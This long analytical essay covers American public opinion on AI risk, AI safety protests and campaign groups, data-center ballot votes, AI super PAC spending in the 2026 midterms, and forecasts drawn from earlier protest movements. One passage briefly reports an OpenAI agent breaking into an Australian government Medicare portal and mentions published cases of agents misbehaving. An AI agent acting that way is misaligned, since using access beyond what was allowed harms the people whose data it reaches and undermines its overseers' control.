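The 2026 polls are less uniform. The figures below on safety versus innovation come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on September 15 and 16. For Politico's two questions, the columns show responses from people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
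| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| See at least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Want to pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Call the risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Majorities of both parties want AI to be safe and think the government has done too little. The parties differ more on how serious the problem is and on whether to stop AI development. Republicans who said in 2026 that the government had done too little were implicitly criticizing a Republican administration, yet the share who said so rose from 53% in the first Annenberg survey to 58% in the second.

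Republicans and Democrats also differ over whether they like AI. In the Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. Independents were the most negative: 64% had an unfavorable view, which suggests that dislike of AI is not limited to Democrats.

The gap on extinction opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of worry stayed the same. Liberals may have become more worried because they came to associate AI with President Trump and technology executives close to him. *Trump and AI* offers limited support for this explanation, since 63% of Democrats thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety and 3% thought the reverse. But the poll cannot show that they held this view of Trump before they became more worried about AI.

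Many voters' views on AI policy do not yet follow party lines. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over which party would handle AI better.

Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI also drew the most answers of "about the same", at 24%. Democrats and Republicans will split on any question that names Harris and Trump, so the smaller gap on AI than on other issues is better evidence of how partisan AI is than the 65 points alone.

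### Few people put AI first

Almost none of this concern appears in answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. The technology category stayed at or below 1% every month from January to September 2026. Only 1% named unemployment in September, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the two categories together would account for about 2%.

Gallup's phrase "this country today" may partly explain why few people name AI, but few people choose it even when pollsters put it on a list. In the June poll for The Argument, 6% of 3,008 registered voters put AI among their top two issues. In the September poll for Bores's organization, AI came last of thirteen issues among 1,502 registered voters. The September result is more convincing because the sponsor had good reason to hope for a higher rank and AI was constantly in the news that month.

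The June poll also shows that voters who fear AI often don't treat it as a top issue. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, all but about 2 points were people who did not rank AI among their top issues. That 2% made up roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI highly, so most of the 6% had another concern in mind, perhaps jobs or data centers. The figures are rounded, and with numbers this small the true proportions could be quite different.

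Other problems also kept AI from ranking higher among Americans' concerns. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported in October that inflation, the top issue for four years, had become more important to Americans than ever. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the midterm elections. If Wlezien is right about Gallup's question, worry about AI could have grown a good deal in such a year without AI moving up the list.

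Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centers, with hardly any difference between the parties. They answered before opposition to data centers rose to 61% and before the September resignation, so some may have changed their minds since.

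Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in the June poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. The jump in opposition to data centers also fits this explanation, because people can see them from the road.

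Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to end the constitutional right to abortion, but they did little to show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Opinion on AI could harden as suddenly if AI began to cause the widespread problems people fear. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority.

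## AI protests, campaign groups and elections, 2023 to 2026

Americans who have acted on their worries about AI have mostly done so by voting against data centers. On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Street protests against the companies building advanced AI have drawn far fewer people. Between March and September 2026, the largest crowd that journalists reported in San Francisco, where several of those companies have offices, was in the hundreds.

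### Street protests since 2023

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe. It held its first protest in May 2023, outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. A year later its supporters demonstrated in several countries before an AI summit in Seoul. These early protests were small, though there are no reliable counts. In 2024 Holly Elmore, who runs the group's American branch, said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy and politics.

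In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had been to a PauseAI protest and found it too small and too brief to put pressure on a company.

Trazzi then organized Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

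On July 11, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a local news site (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so turnout may have grown several times over since March or hardly at all, and the figures are too vague to calculate a doubling time.

The next march was planned for September 17, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Only about two dozen people gathered that morning, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), though more may have joined later. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) describes a "small but vocal contingent" outside OpenAI and Anthropic the next day, a Friday. Either there were two protests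 or one of the accounts has the wrong day.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI, Brussels | No reliable count | – |
| May 2024 | PauseAI, several countries | No reliable count | – |
| 2025 | Hunger strikes in three countries | A handful | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | A few dozen to about 200 | Transformer |
| July 11, 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
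| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| September 18, 2026 | San Francisco | "Small", no count | Eastman |
| November 2026 | San Francisco | No reliable count | – |

### The campaign groups

PauseAI accepts anyone who agrees with its solution, whatever worries them about AI, and tries to appeal to both parties. It does not allow its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI is more confrontational. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. The Stop the AI Race protesters demand only that the heads of AI companies commit to pausing if everyone else does too.

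Other groups work mainly with legislators. ControlAI, based in London, asks members of parliament and Congress to support binding limits on superintelligence. Encode, which a teenager founded in 2020, promotes AI safety laws in American states and in Congress. Humanity Forward, which Andrew Yang started after a presidential campaign focused on job losses from automation, also lobbies Congress. Its first cause was direct cash payments.

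The size of these groups is hard to judge. For example, anyone can join PauseAI's online forum, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people would turn up to a march. Among pro-safety groups, political committees have the best-documented finances, since they must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission.

An open forum also exposes a group to people it cannot control. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's forum over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack", but many people on social media cheered it. Within two days police arrested two more people, who reportedly had no connection to the first man, for shooting at the same house.

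In late 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence then too.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. By September 13 the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026). Because one person can account for many views, this figure is not the number of people who saw the posts.

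Well-known researchers had been giving similar warnings for years, but this time senior people at the company largely agreed, which made their former employee's warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

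Other alarming news came out in the same weeks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Coxon's resignation was the trigger event that most people heard about, but some of what followed may have been a response to these incidents.

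Politicians reacted quickly. Within four days, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). By the end of the month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

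The companies changed their language more than their plans. By September 15, Amodei had endorsed a slowdown and OpenAI had postponed its planned public share sale (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). But by the end of October, Anthropic had filed for its own. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project complained that Amodei seemed unwilling to slow down unless others did too (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

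There is little sign that the resignation led people to protest. The September 17 rally, nine days after Coxon's posts, drew about one person for every seven million views the posts received. Eleven days after the Three Mile Island accident, 30,000 people marched in the same city, but the antinuclear movement already had hundreds of local groups and the AI movement had nothing comparable. The number of people who joined a campaign group or gave money after September 8 would be a fairer test than turnout on one weekday morning, but that number is unclear.

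### The charge that the alarm is manufactured

Eastman, who writes for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, called the September protests a "manufactured AI panic" and pointed to the T-shirts and marching robots. Two days after Coxon resigned, Bolt (2026) questioned the story in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on Townhall, another conservative site. The investor Steve Eisman accused AI executives of trying to "manufacture a crisis" about safety. Wilkins (2026) repeats his accusation approvingly in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, but argues that public distrust of the industry is real and that politicians should act on it.

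The critics are right that the protests were small, but T-shirts are poor evidence that somebody manufactured the protests. Earth Day also had a Washington office and an advertising writer, and the concern behind it was real. Only two dozen people turned out in September, fewer than one would expect if wealthy backers were paying to fake a mass movement.

Company money plays a part in AI politics, mostly in elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a political network that supports stricter rules on AI. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether those rules would suit Anthropic better than its competitors. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a network that opposes strict rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry is spreading fear for its own benefit.

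### Votes against data centers

In November 2026, voters sided against data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Almost 20 of the 41 contests were in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centers and other projects (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

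The measures varied widely. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, only put financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Some measures targeted a specific project. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an article by the journalist Casey Newton, says that at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions. That seems inconsistent with Mills's figure of 27, unless it also includes places that voted down a pro-development proposal.

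Election results show the strength of the opposition more clearly than its effect on construction. Developers abandon projects for many reasons, including cost and a shortage of electricity, so even a full list of cancelled projects would not show how many were stopped by opponents. After the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). That is a forecast of possible delay, and a moratorium of a few months may only move the work elsewhere.

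Most objections to data centers are about electricity bills, water and damage to the environment rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. When told that data centers support services such as Netflix and GPS navigation, participants replied that those already worked fine.

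Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that broader anxiety about AI still affects how people see data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, similarly had the impression that the voters he met were less angry about any one thing AI had done than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A data center gives people a specific place to direct that feeling, much as a reactor site did for the winegrowers of Wyhl.

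The opposition is also unusually bipartisan. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. But a town can only decide how its own land is used. Newton points out that AI companies can build in other states or countries, and a ballot measure in Ohio won't make them test their models for safety.

### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The following figures come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election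 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Competitive races in November | Lost three of three | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |

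Groups that want stricter AI rules spent more on candidates than industry groups did, $44.4 million compared with $27.9 million by Gage's count. Stan cites a tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. The industry figure may be too low. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

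The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. This strategy gives a super PAC an impressive record of wins that means little. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which used the same strategy, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

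The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost. Gage lists two more defeats for the network, in House races in Montana and North Carolina, though Hashim considers South Carolina the only competitive race it entered. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

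Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Gage credits them with eleven wins in eleven attempts, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates they beat were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

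Party seems to have mattered much more than AI money on either side. Public First, the safety movement's group, backed Democrats who won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, and Republicans who lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida. The clearest test was in Florida's 25th district, where the industry's group, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won despite a very bad year for the industry, though one race proves little.

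### Did AI decide any races?

Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues concluded that no candidate would be able to credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote. After the vote, Hashim judged that AI had decided only certain local races and ballot measures. This is consistent with Buchanan's post-election poll, in which AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

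Gage cites an NBC exit poll that seems to show the opposite, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question asked about AI directly, so people could call it a major factor and say the same of inflation, healthcare and the war. Buchanan's respondents had to weigh AI against other issues. His 1% is the better guide to how many votes AI swayed by itself, though it will miss people for whom AI was one reason among several.

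*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped shape key contests. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Mamo noted that Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, but only Shapiro won.

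Politicians nevertheless behaved as if AI mattered, which is some evidence of political force. In mid-September Wilkins wrote that neither party was willing to take on the industry. But by the end of the campaign, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats over their own links to data centers.

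*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that super PACs funded by the industry were also changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

Few of these advertisements were about losing control of AI. One exception was an advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Democrats mainly accused Republicans of backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers.

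### Laws, bills and promises

Congress had passed no law on the dangers of advanced AI by early December 2026. The binding rules that existed came mostly from insider advocacy. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had promoted from inside regulatory bodies, though the EU has since postponed some of the act's other requirements. New York also passed its RAISE Act before the marches of 2026. Measures short of a law can be easily reversed, as when President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

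| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | September 2026 | Bill |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 29, 2026 | Voluntary |
| Local measures against data centers | November 3, 2026 | Some binding, others only statements of opposition |
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | December 3, 2026 | Promised by December 31 |

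The Sanders–Casar bill is the most ambitious. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The more moderate FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties but has not become law either.

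The White House accord is a set of promises. It became more concrete on December 3, when Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that publicly misses a deadline will be embarrassed, but the accord is not legally binding. By the standard used for the earlier movements, neither the accord nor the bills count as the end point for measuring how long public concern took to become political force.

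A federal law became more likely after the election. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Democrats promised hearings and subpoenas. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Newton is more cautious, because Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules.

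Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can also veto any bill. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, since he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. On the morning after the election, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster and eleven to override a veto.

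## The cases side by side and what they imply for AI

Four of the eight earlier movements won a binding law within about a year of taking off, although one of those laws covered only California. Two others took four to six years. German opponents of nuclear power waited 27 years, and the nuclear freeze campaign faded before it won anything binding. These intervals give a rough forecast for AI, but they vary widely, and the forecast depends heavily on whether the AI movement has taken off yet.

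### Dates and intervals

| Movement | First organized warning | Takeoff | Peak mobilization | First binding law | Warning to takeoff | Takeoff to peak | Takeoff to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, US | Sept. 1962 | Jan. 1969 | April 1970 | Jan. 1970 | 6 years | 15 months | 11 months |
| Nuclear test ban | 1956 | Nov. 1957 | Nov. 1961 | Sept. 1963 | About 1 year | 4 years | 5 years 10 months |
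| Nuclear freeze | April 1980 | Nov. 1980 | June 1982 | None before it faded | 7 months | 19 months | – |
| Civil rights, US | 1909 | Feb. 1960 | Aug. 1963 | July 1964 | 51 years | 3½ years | 4 years 5 months |
| Nuclear power, US | 1958 | Aug. 1976 | Sept. 1979 | 1976 (California) | 18 years | 3 years | Same year |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 1971 | Feb. 1975 | March 2011 | 2002 | 4 years | 36 years | 27 years |
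| GM crops, Europe | 1980s | 1996 | No mass marches | 1997 | 7–16 years | – | About 1 year |
| Climate strikes | 1989 | Nov. 2018 | Sept. 2019 | June 2019 (Britain) | 29 years | 10 months | Under 8 months |
| **AI** | 2023 | Sept. 2026, if at all | Nov. 2026 so far | None | 3 years or more | – | – |

The dates for AI are the least certain. The warning came in 2023, when PauseAI and similar groups began campaigning. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best candidate for a takeoff.

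Protests have become more frequent since then. In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). On November 21, PauseAI marched through London from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the crowd at around 1,000 and says PauseAI called it the group's largest rally to date. The Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS also reports close to 1,000 in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, but the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı says only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Hundreds marched the same route on December 5, this time with Extinction Rebellion among the organizers. But a San Francisco protest had already drawn hundreds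 in July, so it is unclear how much the crowds have grown.

No national law on advanced AI has yet come from mass pressure. On a strict reading, the first binding law would be the European Union's AI Act of 2024 for AI and the American car exhaust law of 1965 for environmentalism.

### Long groundwork, sudden growth, then a law?

These dates are weaker evidence than they appear to be for a simple pattern of long groundwork, followed by a takeoff within months and a law one to five years later.

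Five of the eight movements spent six years or more between warning and takeoff. The two campaigns against nuclear weapons took about a year or less, but both drew on older peace groups, so some of their groundwork came before the official start. Longer groundwork did not lead to faster laws. Civil rights campaigners prepared for 51 years and then needed more than four to win the Civil Rights Act, while American environmentalists prepared for six and needed less than one to win a law.

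The takeoff is sudden partly by definition, because a movement that only grew slowly would have no takeoff date to put in the table.

The interval of one to five years is wrong for most of the cases, whose laws came either earlier or later than that. Only the civil rights movement falls clearly inside it, and the GM campaign is at the lower edge.

For the quickest laws, officials already had a text or a procedure to use. Congress had draft pollution laws, Britain had a climate target it could raise, and European ministers could refuse to approve a GM crop. By contrast, the test ban and the freeze needed the Soviet Union's consent, and the German phaseout needed a change of government.

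AI campaigners who want testing rules are in a fairly good position because Congress already has bills on the subject. A worldwide limit on superintelligence would need China's agreement, so the nuclear test ban is a better guide to how long it might take.

Seven of the eight movements held mass protests, and four of those seven won their first law before their largest protest. A campaign therefore doesn't need a march of a million people before it asks for legislation.

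### Which past year does AI resemble?

The next table gives the best available poll figures from around the time of each takeoff. Pollsters asked very different questions, so only large differences mean much.

| Movement | Concern | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, US | 55% called local air pollution serious (1968) | 1.6% named it unprompted (1968) |
| Nuclear test ban | 64% would stop tests if others did (1957) | 64% named war, especially nuclear war (1959) |
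| Nuclear freeze | 72% favored one (1981) | No figure |
| Civil rights, US | No comparable figure | About 5% (December 1962) |
| Nuclear power, US | 56% opposed a plant nearby (1978) | No figure |
| Nuclear power, Germany | No figure | No figure |
| GM crops, Europe | 33–51% opposed in three countries (1996) | No figure |
| Climate strikes, Britain | No comparable figure | 9% picked the environment from a list (2017) |
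| **AI, US** | 73% concerned about human survival (September 2026) | 1% (September 2026) |

In its level of public concern, AI most resembles the nuclear freeze in 1981. The 73% comes from a Quinnipiac University poll, and other questions give similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Like the freeze campaign, the AI campaign may have little persuading left to do.

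The closest match to AI in salience is the environment in 1968, when 1.6% of Americans named it. The share would probably have been lower on Gallup's stricter question.

Street protests about AI draw roughly as many people as the American movement against nuclear power did between August 1976, when a few hundred people protested at Seabrook, and April 1977, when more than 2,000 did. The movement around AI is further along at the ballot box. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026, compared with 34 of 37 city and county votes won by the nuclear freeze in 1982. But the freeze went before about a third of the American electorate that year, and the data center measures reached far fewer people.

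On polls alone, AI resembles the campaign against clock changes about as closely as it resembles environmentalism in 1968. Three of the years compared here came shortly before rapid growth, which is encouraging for campaigners. But clock changes are also widely disliked while almost nobody treats them as a priority, and the campaign against them has made no progress for years.

### From 200 marchers to a million

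The usual way to forecast a growing movement is to calculate its doubling time and assume it continues. The San Francisco protest of March 2026 drew at most about 200 people, and the London march eight months later drew about 1,000. That gives a doubling time of

8 months × ln 2 / ln(1,000/200) = 3.4 months

Growing to 100,000 people, a hundred times the size of London's crowd, would take 6.6 more doublings, or 23 months. Growing to one million would take ten doublings from London's size, or 34 months. At this rate, 100,000 people would march in October 2028 and a million about a year later.

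The result depends heavily on the crowd estimates. The March protest may have drawn only about 50 people, and "hundreds" in London might mean 500.

| March 2026 | November 2026 | Doubling time | 100,000 people | One million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.9 months | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 3.4 months | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| 200 | 500 | 6.1 months | Autumn 2030 | June 2032 |

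Other starting points give even stranger results. Torrez counted about two dozen people in San Francisco on September 17. Between then and the London march in November, turnout doubled every twelve days, as fast as the 1960 sit-ins spread between cities. At that rate, a million people would be marching by the end of March 2027. If we measure instead from London's 1,000 marchers in November to the hundreds who marched there in December, the movement is shrinking. Comparing San Francisco with London is also unfair, because London is about ten times the size and has different organizers.

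The main problem is that past movements did not grow smoothly. Better counts would help, but they would not fix this. From November 2018 to March 2019, the number of climate strikers doubled about every 18 days. If that had continued until September 20, about 2.3 billion people would have joined the strikes, almost a third of the world's population, but organizers counted 7.6 million over that whole week.

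The same method can also miss a surge. The share of Americans naming the environment as a top problem fell from 2.0% in 1966 to 1.6% in 1968. Anyone extending that trend would have forecast about 1.3% for 1970, but the actual figure was 16.5%.

Extrapolation worked for a while in one case. Turnout at Seabrook doubled about every four months up to June 1978. Growth at that rate would have brought about 270,000 people to a protest in September 1979, and nearly 200,000 came to the New York rally that month. Another eighteen months of growth at the same rate, starting from the New York turnout, would have brought out 4.5 million people in March 1981, but only about 7,000 marched in Harrisburg.

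The doubling time is useful mainly for working out how much growth a forecast requires. For a million people to march by the end of 2027, turnout would have to double every six weeks for over a year. The climate strikes grew faster than that for a few months, but they could spread through schools.

### An estimate from the intervals

The time from takeoff to law may be a better guide, since it includes the jumps and stalls of real movements. Excluding the California law, because New York has already passed a state law on AI safety, leaves seven movements. If public concern about AI risk took off in September 2026, their intervals give the following dates for a first national law.

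| If AI takes as long as | First national law |
|---|---|
| Climate strikes (Britain) | May 2027 |
| Environment (US) | August 2027 |
| GM crops (Europe) | Autumn 2027 |
| Civil rights (US) | February 2031 |
| Nuclear test ban | July 2032 |
| Nuclear power (Germany) | 2053 |
| Nuclear freeze | Never, or 2033 if the 1987 missile treaty counts |

A first law could reasonably come anywhere from May 2027 to the middle of 2032, and there is a substantial chance that none comes at all. The middle case falls in 2031. No movement won its first law between one and four years after takeoff, so 2028 or 2029 would be less typical than an average suggests. Three of the seven dates fall before 2028, early enough to matter even on the AI Futures Project's short timeline.

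If the autumn's protests were not a takeoff, the outlook is much worse. The AI campaign's first protests were more than three and a half years ago, and both campaigns against nuclear weapons had taken off by that point. The other six movements took between 4 and 51 years. The same intervals, counted from 2023, would put AI's takeoff between 2027 and 2074, and three of the six would put it in 2041 or later. Whether the autumn was a takeoff changes the forecast far more than any uncertainty about crowd sizes does, so the most useful thing to watch in early 2027 is whether the protests keep growing.

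### Campaigns that never grew

The eight movements are in the table because they became large enough for historians and sociologists to study. Nobody keeps a similar record of campaigns that stayed small. This biases the estimate in two ways.

This selection of cases makes takeoffs look more common than they are. Americans started no mass movement after the StarLink corn recall of 2000. They took three years to start one after the *Lucky Dragon* fallout of 1954, and the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1958 did not spread. A forecaster looking only at those events would conclude that triggers usually fail to start a mass movement.

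The estimate also leaves out movements that took off and lost. On February 15, 2003, millions of people around the world marched against a war in Iraq, and the invasion began less than five weeks later. The freeze is the only clear defeat among the estimate's seven cases, and the true proportion of defeats is surely higher.

Three of the seven movements, or 43%, won a law within about a year of takeoff. As a crude correction, if the table is missing seven defeated movements, the rate falls to three in fourteen, or 21%. If there is also only an even chance that concern about AI has taken off, the rate falls to about 11%. This puts the chance that public pressure wins a national American law before the end of 2027 somewhere between 10 and 40%.

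Current politics supports the upper half of that range, because AI campaigners, like environmentalists in 1969, have draft bills and allies in Congress. But President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, whereas Nixon wanted to be seen as protecting the environment.

The selection also leaves out campaigns that won without a mass movement, several of which Harrison (2023) describes in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. In 1974, environmental groups began publicizing the theory that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The first American bans followed in 1977. In Kazakhstan, a movement against nuclear tests began in 1989 and forced the cancellation of 11 of the 18 tests planned that year. The test site closed two years later.

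In Harrison's most recent example, opponents succeeded with almost no street protest. Harvard researchers planned to fly equipment over northern Sweden to prepare for experiments on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups published a letter against the flight, and an advisory committee put it on hold about a month later. Harrison points out that a university is easier to embarrass than a company with billions of dollars invested, so the case is a poor guide to AI, but it shows that opponents can stop a project before the public has heard much about it.

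### The 3.5% rule

Activists often hope to reach 3.5% of the population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no nonviolent campaign had failed when at least that share took an active part at its peak. That would be about 12 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in Britain, or 2,400 times the crowd PauseAI drew in London.

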